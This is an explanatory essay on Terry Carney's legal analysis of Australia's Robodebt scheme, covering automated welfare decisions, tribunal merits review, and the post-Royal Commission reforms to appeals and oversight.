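# Terry Carney on automated decision-making and merits review in social security

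## Who is Terry Carney, and why did he say Robodebt was unlawful?

Terry Carney is an Australian legal scholar who studies social security law and how agencies' use of automated decisions affects people's legal protections. He is an emeritus professor at the University of Sydney Law School and an associate investigator at the Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society. For nearly forty years he also sat part-time on the federal tribunals that review social security decisions. He became widely known through Robodebt, a scheme in which the Australian government used averaged tax data to raise hundreds of thousands of welfare debts that it later admitted had no legal basis. According to the biographical note in his lecture *Australian Social Services Scandals* (2026), he was instrumental in the tribunal's rulings against the scheme. The government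 did not reappoint him, and he took his argument to the public. In The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, he said that another term would probably have delayed him in doing so by months.

### The path of a disputed payment

Someone who thinks that Centrelink, the agency that pays social security, has got a payment or a debt wrong must first ask an authorised review officer, a Centrelink official, to reconsider the decision. The department allows 49 days for this, and some reviews take far longer. Carney (2026) points out in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that during Robodebt the department also sent people back to the original decision-maker before the review officer would act, though no statute required this step.

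The person can go to a tribunal only after this. The tribunal was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) until October 2024, when the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART) replaced it. Both have had two tiers for social security cases, and either side can appeal a first-tier loss to the second tier without permission. The Federal Court hears further appeals on questions of law.

The tribunal conducts merits review, which means its members decide the facts for themselves and make the decision again as if they were the original official, aiming for the "correct or preferable" one. Where the law leaves a choice, such as whether special circumstances justify waiving a debt, they make that choice too, though they normally follow lawful government policy. A judge conducting judicial review decides only whether the official acted lawfully and followed a fair process. The judge can strike down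 an unlawful decision but cannot waive the debt out of sympathy or substitute a figure that seems fairer. The tribunal is also the practical choice for a person on benefits because it is free and informal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which is separate from the tribunal and the courts, investigates complaints and the running of whole programs, reports its findings and recommends changes, but cannot overturn a decision.

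### How Robodebt worked

People on working-age payments, such as unemployment benefit, report their earnings every fortnight, and Centrelink uses those reports to set each fortnight's payment. Centrelink had long compared the reports with Tax Office records. *The New Digital Future for Welfare* (Carney, 2018) describes the older system, in which this comparison found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff chose about seven per cent of these to investigate. They then obtained the real fortnightly figures from the person or, if necessary, compelled employers and banks to hand over records.

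Robodebt removed the investigation. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Federal Court's class-action ruling in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), and its online version began in July 2016. The Tax Office knew a person's total pay over a period, often many months long. Centrelink's program divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with the person's own reports. Centrelink asked the person to explain any gap. If they could not, it treated the gap as an overpayment and sought to recover it, sometimes by taking tax refunds or using private debt collectors.

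Carney's 2018 article describes Robodebt's method as machine learning, but at its core it was division and subtraction. By 2026 he was describing it as little more than an old data match with the human investigators removed. His legal argument never depended on how sophisticated the software was.

A simplified example, with invented payment rules, shows the fault. Suppose a person on benefit can earn $150 a fortnight before losing any of it, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. A woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. Her job then ends, and she claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting no income. Centrelink pays her exactly what it owes. But the Tax Office has only her income for the whole year, $13,000, which the program averages to $500 a fortnight. The program therefore calculates that she earned $350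 above the $150 limit, and was overpaid $175, in each fortnight she was on benefit. Over 13 fortnights, the false debt reaches $2,275.

Carney says Robodebt raised 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, and that the rate rose from 20,000 debts a year to 20,000 a week at its peak. These rates are less precise than they seem. The Ombudsman's 20,000 a year was the number of compliance interventions, not all of which necessarily led to a debt. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* describes the 20,000 a week, which the scheme reached before Christmas 2016, as debt notifications.

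The dollar figures vary by date and by what they count. In June 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully raised at least $1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million of that amount. Carney, citing the Royal Commission that reported in July 2023, gives a figure of $1.751 billion in debts to be repaid or written off. His later total of $2.4 billion roughly equals that figure plus the two class-action settlements, $112 million in 2021 and $548.5 million in 2025.

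### The argument of 2018

Peter Hanks, a barrister, made much the same argument before Carney did, in 2017. That year a Senate committee also recommended that the department go back to calculating debts from actual fortnightly earnings. Carney replied in the *UNSW Law Journal Forum* that the law already required this.

Carney begins with the Social Security Act 1991, under which a person owes a debt only where a specific provision creates one. The relevant provision makes a debt of the difference between what Centrelink paid and what the person was entitled to. For working-age payments, the Act fixes that entitlement each fortnight on the person's gross income in that fortnight, with credits that soften the effect of irregular work. It does not allow officials to use an average instead of the real figure. The data-matching legislation did not help Centrelink either, because although it allowed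 the agency to act on a match after 28 days' notice, the only new debt it created was for overpayments made during the notice period.

In *McDonald v Director-General of Social Security* (1984), the Full Federal Court held that social security law places no formal burden of proof on either side; the decision-maker simply has to be satisfied of the relevant facts. The judges also explained that an official who cannot tell whether a pensioner's circumstances have changed has no ground for cancelling the pension, so it continues. Carney argues that, by the same reasoning, there is no debt unless Centrelink can establish that it exists and how large it is. He calls this a "practical" onus. In shorter pieces for a wider readership, he writes simply that Centrelink bears the onus of proof, which is easier to follow but loses a distinction the court carefully drew.

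*McDonald* also contains the best material for defending the scheme. Justice Woodward accepted that a decision-maker may draw an unfavourable inference when only one side knows the facts and that side offers no evidence of them. A lawyer for the department could have argued that a worker's earnings are such facts. The circumstances Carney sets out weaken this argument. Centrelink was asking for payslips from as far back as 2010, but until late 2016 its own website had advised people to keep them for six months. It also had legal powers to get the same records from employers and banks, so a person's failure to produce payslips was weak grounds for an unfavourable inference.

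Carney then turns to the strength of the evidence. In *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938) the High Court kept the ordinary civil test, the balance of probabilities, but required stronger proof for graver allegations, and warned against "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences". Carney considers an alleged welfare debt grave enough to require stronger proof, because it carries a stigma, may harm a person's credit standing, and may have to be disclosed when applying for admission to a profession.

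An average cannot meet that standard. In *Robo-Debt Illegality*, a post from April 2018, Carney (2018) compares the method to working out one fortnight's rainfall by dividing the annual total by 26. The answer is right only if the amount never varies, as with a person who held a single job at constant pay. For anyone else, an average shows neither that a debt exists nor how large it is. In the invented example, there was no debt. If the same person had earned $350 in one of her fortnights on benefit and not reported it, the true overpayment would be $100, but averaging would produce $2,362.50. The Ombudsman's 2017 report contained real cases of both kinds. When the debts were properly calculated, one man's fell from $3,777.43 to zero, and one woman's from $2,203.24 to $332.21.

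The argument depends mostly on this last step. If averaged income is no evidence of what someone earned in a given fortnight, the debt fails on the ordinary civil standard of proof, and applying *Briginshaw* further weakens the case for it.

Carney accepted that Centrelink could use data-matching and treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate. It could ask the person for records first, and might even calculate a minimum debt from bank deposits. For cases already before the tribunal, he preferred that members set the averaged debt aside and send the case back with a direction to use actual earnings. He did not recommend finding that the person owed nothing, because Centrelink might have overpaid some people, though usually by less than the averaged debt.

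### From denial to settlement

The department publicly maintained that the scheme had a legal basis. Carney complained that the department had never explained its reasoning to the Ombudsman, parliamentary committees or the tribunal, whose adverse rulings it did not appeal. A year later, in the LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, he reported the only justification he had seen, which was that people had adequate opportunities to correct the record by lodging documents. By this account, which is an opponent's, the department considered the process fair because people had a chance to reply, whereas Carney thought they had nothing to reply to until Centrelink had established a debt.

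Officials had reason to doubt the scheme's legality well before Carney published. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that in late 2014 lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the Act's fortnightly calculation. The department advised that the scheme would need new legislation. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

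The government conceded only after litigation. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, filed a test case for Madeleine Masterton in February 2019, and in May the government wiped her debt, which left the court with nothing to decide. A second client, Deanna Amato, learned of her $2,754 debt only when the government took her tax refund of $1,709.87. Centrelink had sent eight letters to an old address, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019). The government cancelled this debt too, but the case continued because the government would not agree to pay interest, as Carney explains in comments the University of Sydney published in December 2023.

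Pro Bono Australia reported that an internal Centrelink email on 19 November 2019 announced the end of debts based on averaging alone. Eight days later, with the government's consent, Justice Davies made orders that Amato's debt was unlawful. The government also conceded that it had acted unlawfully in adding a 10 per cent penalty and seizing the refund. The orders, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court*, describe how Centrelink spread her income for the 2012 financial year over 26 fortnights and record the lack of probative material, which is the substance of Carney's final step.

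The class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, extended the result to other people. On 11 June 2021 the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of $112 million, on top of refunds, after the Commonwealth admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging. The court declared invalid any debt decision that relied solely on averaged tax data, unless other evidence showed that the person was likely to have earned a constant fortnightly income. Carney had allowed the same exception. About 202,000 members of the class received nothing, because Centrelink had calculated their debts from payslips and bank statements they had supplied. The judge thought they would probably fail to show that an automated letter had invalidated an accurate calculation. Both cases ended by agreement, so neither produced a ruling, after contested argument, on Carney's use of *McDonald* or *Briginshaw*.

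The 2021 judgment found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then made thousands of internal documents public, and in September 2024 two members of the class sought to reopen the settlement. They alleged misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires an official to have known, or been recklessly indifferent to whether, an act was unlawful and would cause harm. The parties reached a new agreement in 2025. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the earlier approval and approved up to $548.5 million more, of which $475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people had registered to claim, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Those who had repaid averaged debts can take a fixed $1,750 or ask for an individual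 assessment of their losses. Beach remarked that misfeasance is not easy to prove, and the settlement does not decide whether any official committed it.

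## When does a computer's output count as a decision, and what reasons come with it?

A tribunal can review only decisions. If a computer program cuts a pension and no official has considered the case, the government could argue that nobody made a decision. Carney (2020), in *Automation in Social Security*, explains that social security law had dealt with this problem long before Robodebt. From 1989 the law allowed officials to record decisions by computer, and from 1999 to make them by computer. Since 2001 it has deemed a computer's output to be a decision, whether or not a person was involved.

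Some payments already had such a rule. Section 75A of the Social Security Act 1991 covers an age pension that Centrelink pays on the basis of computer data. It applies when a provision of the Act automatically ends or reduces the pension and a computer program approved by the Secretary, who heads the department, makes the change. The law then treats the Secretary as having decided that the provision applies to that person's pension. The pensioner can challenge that decision like any other.

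Without such a rule, a computer's output may not count as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of the Full Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter from the Tax Office was not a decision to waive interest on a tax debt, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. A deeming provision makes that process unnecessary, so automation does not by itself prevent a social security recipient from seeking review.

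### Outputs that are not yet final

Deeming does not help someone whose case has not yet reached an outcome. In *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990), the High Court held that a reviewable decision is generally one that is "final or operative and determinative", so the steps leading up to it do not usually count. *Bond* concerned a statute on judicial review, but Carney and a 2024 consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department both treat it as limiting internal and tribunal review too.

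The limit affects the demerit points that unemployed people can receive under the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF). A person who misses a required activity may get a point, and a phone app uses a green, orange or red zone to show how close they are to a penalty. Carney argued in 2020 that nobody can seek review of a point, because it is only a step towards a decision. Yet a point often depends on whether the person had an acceptable excuse. Centrelink officials are legally responsible for judging excuses, but Carney wrote that front-desk clerks at private employment agencies were checking them against a standard list.

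The tribunal can review any penalty that follows, but by then its members may be trying to establish whether a document is missing because the connection dropped out during the upload or because the person never sent it. Carney reports in his 2025 lecture that Deloitte, a consulting firm that examined the system for the government, counted 192,915 people who received demerits in one quarter, about 30 per cent of those subject to the rules. He also reports the Ombudsman's finding that the agencies' choices play a "pivotal role" in moving people towards penalties, although those choices are not reviewable decisions.

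The Job Seeker Classification Instrument has larger consequences. It predicts a person's risk of long-term unemployment and assigns them to a stream of employment services, from online self-service to well-funded help for people with complex needs. The government developed it decades ago using logistic regression, a standard method of estimating a probability from several characteristics. The weight it gives each characteristic is secret, and Carney found no data on how often it misclassifies people.

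Carney's chapter *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) explains that Australian caseworkers have little power to override the classification. In Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia, caseworkers use similar tools but make the final choice. In exceptional cases, an Australian health professional can reassess someone who has special barriers to work or whose circumstances have changed significantly. Everyone else must meet the requirements of their assigned stream to keep their payment, and cannot ask the tribunal to change the stream. In May 2026 the Australian government announced that it would replace the tool.

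Under Robodebt, officials could keep people from the tribunal by not finishing a case. Carney, citing evidence to the Royal Commission, says officials deliberately refused to make the legally final decision, and delayed it when alleged debtors pressed for one. Until Centrelink made that decision, it did not have to tell people about external review, and they could not apply for it, so they could only keep arguing with Centrelink or give up. This complicates Carney's 2020 account, which presented robodebts as computer outputs that the deeming provisions had made reviewable. Those provisions could help only once there was an outcome that could be deemed a decision. A rule that treated a prolonged failure to decide as a decision would address the practice more directly than a wider definition of "decision".

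### Where Carney draws the line

Carney wants a wider definition, at least for social security, but it would cover only some of the steps before a final outcome, because few of them do the kind of harm that justifies an individual review. In his 2026 law review article, he argues that it should cover the classification tool, since the tool affects a person's ability to meet the conditions of their payment. He would exclude software that selects people for investigation over possible fraud or overpayment. In his view, this software does no harm beyond identifying a possible fraud, and selecting people this way is like a human investigator deciding which cases to take first. He would leave a regulator to deal with any bias in the software.

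The comparison with a human investigator is weaker than it looks, because a prejudiced investigator affects only their own cases, while a flawed program can apply the same prejudice to everyone it screens. Carney himself attributes the harm of automated errors to their speed and scale. An investigation also burdens an innocent person, who may have to find old payslips and may fear losing their income. Carney concedes in a footnote that automated suspicion can threaten people's rights and privacy.

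A better argument for drawing the line in the same place is that if an investigation produces a debt, the tribunal can decide afresh whether the person owes it, and the software's flag carries no weight. A job seeker has no comparable opportunity to have the classification itself reconsidered. But a person whom the software repeatedly flags and investigators repeatedly clear never receives a decision to challenge, and would have to rely on a regulator or the Ombudsman.

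On the scope of a decision, Carney cites *Deliberation and Automation*, a 2019 article in which the legal scholars Yee-Fui Ng and Maria O'Sullivan ask when a decision is a decision. Deliberation, the element missing in *Pintarich*, does not distinguish Carney's two examples, a classification and a computer-generated fraud alert, because officials need not deliberate over either. His own test depends on how the output affects the person.

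Carney reports that Victoria Adelmant and Jennifer Raso doubt that single decisions are still the right thing to challenge. Their 2025 article concerns Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, which relies on a chain of data that includes earnings reported by employers. The officials whom claimants contact may know little about how a result was reached, and may depend on someone else to correct it. If an employer reported wages on the wrong date, a tribunal could correct that month's payment, but the error might return the next month unless the employer changed its reporting. That is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but a tribunal with power to replace the decision is still useful because the claimant needs that month's money.

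### Does a fresh decision need the original reasons?

Carney argued in 2020 that merits review makes the official's reasons "otiose", meaning that they serve no purpose. Many European countries rely mainly on administrative courts, which need reasons to test whether a decision was lawful. An Australian tribunal decides the case afresh, so it can reach the right result even if the official gave bad reasons or none.

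His 2023 chapter, *The Automated Welfare State*, seems to take the opposite view. He argues that automation undermines review after the event, by both courts and tribunals, because it leaves the reviewer with inadequate reasons or none. His example is the rule against bias in judicial review. A person might need to prove that the program's data or code was biased, or that an official had deferred to its output, but might have no way of getting the evidence.

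The two positions agree about courts, but the 2023 claim goes too far about tribunals, at least once a hearing has begun. Around 210 first-tier rulings went against Robodebt, although, as Carney notes, the details of its method remained obscure even to the experienced lawyers who challenged it in the Federal Court. The figures in a file could reveal what the department had not explained. A long run of identical fortnightly earnings suggested averaging, because most recipients' earnings fluctuated. When the Royal Commission needed to identify unlabelled Robodebt cases among the tribunal's files, the search relied on this clue.

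Reasons matter much more before the hearing. Someone who does not know why Centrelink reduced a payment cannot easily tell whether it made a mistake, whether to appeal, or which records to bring. The 2023 chapter contrasts Robodebt with a Swedish student welfare program, where case officers explained how they had treated variations in income and gave people an immediate chance to correct wrong information. Carney's 2020 claim is right about the tribunal's power to decide a case, but it leaves out people's need for reasons when they decide whether to appeal and prepare their case.

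### What the tribunal can see

A fresh decision also requires the facts, and on this point the 2020 article draws on Carney's long experience as a tribunal member. Centrelink's ADEX and MultiCal systems calculate payment rates and debts, and print the arithmetic in codes and acronyms meant for staff. A tribunal file commonly contained several hundred pages of this material, and sometimes a thousand or so. The 2023 chapter adds that internal review officers had little time and often looked for basic mistakes, such as whether Centrelink had wrongly recorded someone as part of a couple. They could miss a less obvious keying error that tribunal members had the skills to find, but few cases reached the tribunal.

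If Centrelink wrongly reduces a payment and the person challenges the reduction within 13 weeks of being notified, they can recover the full shortfall. If they challenge it later, they can normally recover money only from the date of the correction. This limit doesn't apply if the original notice was inadequate, so how much someone receives can depend on the exact wording of an old letter. Centrelink did not keep or supply a formatted copy, so tribunal members had to search for the words in strings of raw data. Carney says Centrelink could readily have regenerated the letter.

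For most of its life, the Social Security Appeals Tribunal, which later became part of the AAT, received a person's whole file and could search Centrelink's mainframe computer. Members could discover, for example, that a person had reported their income properly but Centrelink had recorded it under family payments instead of unemployment benefit. The tribunal then lost its access to the mainframe, and Centrelink began sending only the documents it considered relevant. The change matched the AAT's practice in other areas and made the tribunal more independent of Centrelink. Carney believes it also prevented members from finding errors that nobody had suspected.

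Carney gives no figures for how many errors the old access revealed, so the size of the loss is unknown. But his example limits his claim about reasons, because a tribunal can do without the agency's explanation only if it can see the facts the agency overlooked. An official who does not realise that income is recorded in the wrong file has no reason to send the tribunal that file.

The tribunal also depends on Centrelink's computers after it finds a mistake. It may calculate the new payment itself, but Carney says that members virtually always direct Centrelink to do so because the calculations are so complex.

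### How much explanation is enough?

Carney borrows from Henrik Palmer Olsen and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that people need an explanation of "the human interaction with the output", not of the algorithm's inner workings. Carney applies this to merits review by asking whether the person understands the basis for the decision and the information that went into it. The Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, took a similar position in a 2026 submission on automated disability decisions. It added that automation may be inappropriate where nobody can assess whether the decision is lawful.

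This standard would have worked well for Robodebt. With a letter explaining the averaging, people would have known what to dispute without seeing any computer code. The standard works less well for the classification tool, which predicts by comparing a person with others. Such a tool might count long service with one employer as a disadvantage. A job seeker who knew this still could not tell whether the prediction was accurate, and no outside expert can check it while the weightings are secret. By 2026 Carney wanted the code to be available as well.

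Georgia van Toorn and Jackie Leach Scully's *Unveiling algorithmic power* (2023) drew on interviews about automation in disability services and found that people formed their own understandings and judgments of algorithms they might not fully comprehend. This gives some support to Olsen's point, though a person may believe a system is unfair and still not know which fact in their own case to contest.

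Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data, makes decisions harder to explain. In 2020 Carney called it the largest challenge still to come. He thought governments would inevitably adopt it, because it could outperform officials on quality as well as cost, but he warned against attributing "magical differences" to it. He suggested a benchmark, based on an idea from the computing pioneer Alan Turing, in which people would judge human and computer decisions without knowing which were which. Such a comparison could show which method produced better decisions overall, but not why a particular person's decision was wrong.

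Carney doubted that other protections would be enough. European Union law allows people to ask for a human decision, but Olsen and colleagues warned that the human may simply confirm the computer's answer. The American legal scholar Susan Morse expected governments to confine machine learning to safe uses when they could not fully explain how it worked. Carney thought this expectation "somewhat heroic" after Robodebt, where the desire for savings had gone unchecked.

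### When the law adopts the score

By 2023 Carney was also concerned that governments would redesign the law to suit the technology, replacing discretion with fixed rules. This would limit merits review, because a tribunal has only the choices that the law gives the original official.

Before modern automation, changes to the test for disability payments had already left officials and tribunals with much less about the individual to consider. The invalid pension once depended on whether a particular applicant had an 85 per cent incapacity for work. In the 1990s the test became more abstract. It depended on whether people with the applicant's kind of impairment could do any job anywhere in the country, and it required a minimum score on a set of impairment tables.

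In 2021 the agency that runs the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities, proposed having independent assessors score applicants with standard tools. These scores would have replaced judgments based on the applicants' own medical reports, and would also have generated one of 400 template budgets. The agency shelved the plan that July. Carney says the plan risked creating "grey holes", areas of decision-making effectively beyond outside review, and cites a 2025 article he wrote with van Toorn on the scheme's algorithms.

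A person could still have a formal right of appeal in such a system. But if the law ties the budget to the score, the tribunal may be able to do little more than have the assessment repeated. Repeating it might show that the assessor had used the tool badly, but not whether the tool measured the right things or whether the budget paid for the help the person needed.

The agency has since returned to the idea. In September 2025 it chose a purpose-designed assessment called I-CAN. Accredited assessors would use it in interviews to set budgets without relying on specialist medical reports. Trials were due to begin in mid-2026. Lyons (2025) reported in The Guardian that disability advocates were calling the wider changes "robo-planning". In *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?*, published in the same newspaper, Georgia van Toorn (2025) predicted that the means of review and redress would be "vanishingly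 thin".

In 2020 Carney thought automated casework would be much more problematic in the NDIS than in social security, where the law expressly provided for computer decisions. Legislation introduced in 2026 addresses that difference. It would permit automated administrative decision-making, among other things, according to the Parliamentary Library's guide, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). In the explanatory memorandum, which Carney quotes, the government says the changes will preserve participants' rights of review and "the important role of a human delegate". But a right of review is worth less if the tribunal has nothing but a score to reconsider. In a legal analysis of the NDIS reforms, Falck argues that they achieve ends similar to Robodebt's by lawful means. A scoring formula authorised by Parliament would not have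 the legal weakness that made Robodebt vulnerable in court.

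## Can tribunals and ombudsmen correct errors made at this scale?

Carney ruled against Robodebt five times in 2017. Bill Shorten, later the minister for government services, said that the first ruling came on 8 March and that, since 2016, other tribunal decisions had questioned averaging. ABC News (2023) reported that Carney gave the fifth in September, the same month that Cabinet refused to renew his appointment. He reasoned, and argued in print the following year, that averaged tax data was not enough evidence of a debt. InDaily's *Key speaker set to front robodebt inquiry* (2023) reports that he also concluded the government could not legally enforce such debts. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but Centrelink went on averaging other people's income for two more years.

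### The rulings nobody saw

The AAT's first tier heard social security cases in private and did not publish its reasons. Second-tier hearings and rulings would have been public, but Carney says the department appealed none of about 210 first-tier rulings against Robodebt (in 2023 he gave the number as 220).

Carney told the Royal Commission that the department commonly appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake. According to ABC News, he called its failure to do so with Robodebt "the main reason" the scheme lasted so long. He thought publicity would have ended it much sooner, though not at once.

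Carney reports the Robodebt Royal Commission's finding that the department deliberately avoided appeals because a public loss would have threatened the whole scheme. There is also some evidence of neglect. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the key 2017 ruling. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions that the tribunal made each year. That might explain how one manager missed one ruling, but it hardly explains why nobody appealed any of 210. Someone in government was also counting the decisions that the tribunal overturned, or "set aside". The exhibit list that includes the Commission's *Table of AAT1 Decisions relating to the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) also contains a government email with the subject line "A third 'Set Aside' OCI case at AAT1 Level (now there's a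 fourth!)". OCI was the scheme's official abbreviation.

Tribunal members deciding robodebt cases could also be unaware that colleagues had already rejected averaging. In comments that the University of Sydney published in 2023, Carney said the government neither told all members about the adverse rulings nor mentioned them in later cases, although its "model litigant" rules require it to conduct cases fairly.

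The AAT's leaders were also partly responsible for the secrecy. Carney wrote in 2018 that they could have published anonymised versions of important rulings. He also noticed that victories at the tribunal made a court challenge harder to start. A person generally had to complete the tribunal process before going to court, and few people who reached the tribunal still had a robodebt to contest.

### The seven veils and the Ombudsman

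First-tier secrecy is one of seven failures, or "veils", that Carney listed in an article for the *Alternative Law Journal*, which the legal blog barnoldlaw (2018) excerpted. Government had no standards to prevent the rushed introduction of automated systems, and Centrelink disregarded its ethical duties and the model litigant rules. Legal aid bodies lacked secure funding, and Centrelink settled their potential test cases. Charities and lawyers working for free had too little capacity to fill the gap. Much of politics and the media tolerated breaches of welfare recipients' rights. The watchdogs, including the Ombudsman, also lacked diligence.

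The Ombudsman's 2017 report examined how Centrelink ran the scheme and found inflated debts, but Carney thought the office had made an "unforgivable mistake" in not pressing the question of whether the scheme was lawful. According to Carney, the Royal Commission found that the office had doubts about the scheme's legality but left them out of its reports, and that it had strong powers it did not use. He attributes this to a culture of "keeping in with government". The department also withheld records from the office, a problem that is easier to fix by legislation than the office's culture.

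### One debt in 2,000

Carney's central figure is that only one robodebt in 2,000 (0.05 per cent) reached the tribunal. He divides the number of tribunal cases about robodebts by the 794,000 debts the scheme raised. The Royal Commission's staff had to search debt files to find those cases. The rate implies about 400 cases, which he puts at 1 per cent of the first tier's social security caseload.

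The figure counts debts, and some people had more than one. Even if each of the roughly 400 cases involved a different person, only about one in 1,300 of the 526,000 people affected reached the tribunal.

The larger gap is that nobody counted the internal reviews. Carney explains in a footnote that it was not feasible to find these cases. Nobody knows how many people asked a review officer to reconsider and lost, how many of those then gave up, or how many had a debt reduced or cancelled and so had no reason to go further. The figure shows that the tribunal could not have policed Robodebt case by case, but it does not show where people dropped out or why.

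### Why so few people appealed

Carney blames the effort of appealing, as well as the department's concealment and its refusal to make final decisions. Researchers call this effort "administrative burden", meaning the time, difficulty and distress of dealing with a government program. It is greatest for people with the least money, education and confidence in dealing with officials.

Carney notes that Centrelink for a time deliberately left phone numbers and email addresses off its debt notices, which pushed people towards its website. Some people could not get old payslips because their employers had closed or would not cooperate. Carney wrote in 2018 that others feared they had done something wrong, assumed Centrelink must be right and paid as fast as they could.

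Those who persisted faced two internal reviews. The original decision-maker used to carry out the first, but around 2022 Centrelink replaced it with an explanation from a subject-matter expert. Carney worries that people will mistake this for another compulsory step, and cites British research by Gráinne McKeever on how compulsory internal review keeps people from tribunals. He also fears that a tribunal with more lawyer members will feel like a court and deter applicants. He concedes that researchers have shown the effects of administrative burden in Australian social security, but not yet on access to tribunals. His explanation for the low rate is plausible, but nobody has tested it on Robodebt.

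Online hearings might reduce the effort. Victoria's civil and administrative tribunal tested them in 2018 in a month-long pilot of 65 small claims, and called them fast and cost-effective. Carney doubted in 2020 that they would suit people on social security, many of whom have unreliable internet connections or struggle to find and upload documents. In a face-to-face hearing, a tribunal member can see that someone is distressed or has not understood. Carney feared that if online hearings were optional, too many vulnerable people would choose them and lose this protection. They would also lose it if online hearings were standard.

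Carney gave no figures comparing the results of online and face-to-face hearings, and he accepted that existing tribunals had faults of their own. His later one-in-2,000 figure also helps the case for online hearings, since a face-to-face hearing protects only the people who get one. But internal review would still come before an online tribunal.

### The repairs of 2024 and 2025

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the AAT's successor publish first-tier social security rulings with significant legal conclusions or policy implications. It also called for a system to bring such rulings to senior officials' attention, which would address the appeals manager's complaint about volume.

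The ART can now publish anonymised reasons from both tiers. According to Carney, it had published 55 first-tier and 49 second-tier social security rulings by the end of July 2025. That is a little over 2 per cent of the 4,358 social security cases it had finalised by the end of June. Publishing a small share is reasonable if the tribunal picks the rulings that matter, but second-tier social security hearings are no longer public, so outsiders now depend on the tribunal to identify those rulings.

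The law also created a Guidance and Appeals Panel of senior members. The tribunal's president can send it a case that contains an issue important to administrative decisions more generally, provided that doing so would serve the interests of justice. A party can also apply because of such an issue or because an error materially affected the decision. Other members, except judges, must "have regard" to the panel's rulings, a weaker duty than having to follow them. The Administrative Review Council's *Social Security Issues Paper* discusses an earlier proposal for the panel to conduct the second review in social security cases.

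The president must also report systemic errors to the relevant ministers and agencies, and to the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that the government revived in 2024. An agency has three months to tell the Council what it has done about a referral, and the annual reports of the tribunal and the Council must cover referrals and responses. In a March 2024 speech, Justice Emilios Kyrou, the tribunal's president, supported these mechanisms as a way to prevent maladministration like Robodebt's. As Carney sets out the case for them, citing that speech, they make senior tribunal members responsible for identifying widespread faults and let the public see how the government responds. The ART can publish a ruling and refer the problem without the department's cooperation, whereas under the AAT the department could keep a ruling out of public view by not appealing it.

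A 2025 Act requires public servants to assist the Ombudsman's investigations and gives the office more power to obtain records. This addresses the department's withholding of documents during Robodebt. Carney doubts the Act is enough, because the office had not used the powers it already had.

### Testing the reforms on an imaginary scheme

In 2023 the University of Sydney published Carney's opinion that the government's response to the Royal Commission would "guarantee that another Robodebt cannot occur". In 2026 he tested the reforms with a thought experiment and was much less sure that they would prevent another Robodebt. He imagined a new welfare program with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, and a variant that used machine learning or a large language model.

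Carney first considered whether people would know that a computer was making the decisions. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must disclose the use of programs that make, or substantially contribute to, decisions likely to affect people significantly, but they do not have to explain how the programs work. Cabinet documents also remain exempt from freedom of information requests, so the government could keep the crucial details secret.

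The reforms do better on Carney's second question, whether people could get a decision reviewed. The government can no longer hide adverse rulings by declining to appeal. But Carney expects few people to appeal. This weakens the answer to his third question, whether one person's case would lead to action for everyone else, because the tribunal can refer only problems it has noticed.

Finally, Carney asks whether exposing a fault would lead to its correction. A report is due within three months, but nothing compels the agency to fix the fault. At Robodebt's peak rate of 20,000 debts a week, a program could raise another 260,000 debts in that time. Carney calls the overall result "worrying".

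Carney's experiment does not distinguish between two kinds of lawful but faulty scheme. The tribunal can correct a program's factual errors in every case that reaches it, but it must apply a crude method that Parliament has authorised, however many people appeal. Carney's example is a mathematical or factual error, so the experiment leaves out the second kind of scheme, where merits review would be weakest.

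### Income apportionment

The new referral power has had one real trial, which concerned how Centrelink divided earnings between fortnights. The law assigned income to the fortnight in which the person "first earned, derived or received" it. But employers' pay fortnights often overlap two Centrelink fortnights, and a payslip seldom shows which days the person worked. From 2004 to 2020, Centrelink split earnings using assumed dates, even when it had no evidence of the real ones. This produced at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments, which were often small in any one fortnight but could add up.

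In August 2024 a senior AAT panel that included Kyrou held that the practice was unlawful. The department paused recovery of the affected debts, and in December Kyrou made the issue the ART's first systemic referral. Carney says the tribunal passed the test of quick identification "with flying colours". That is generous, because the practice had begun twenty years earlier and the Ombudsman had reported on it in August 2023, so the referral was quick only when measured from the 2024 ruling. In March 2025 the Council declined to hold an inquiry.

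A majority of the Full Federal Court also found the past practice unlawful, for different reasons, but held that a 2020 amendment made it valid from then on. In *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), the High Court dismissed a further appeal. It held that when an official is satisfied about when a person received income, but cannot be satisfied about when the person earned it, the income counts in the fortnight of receipt, so officials missing that evidence use a known date instead of an assumed one.

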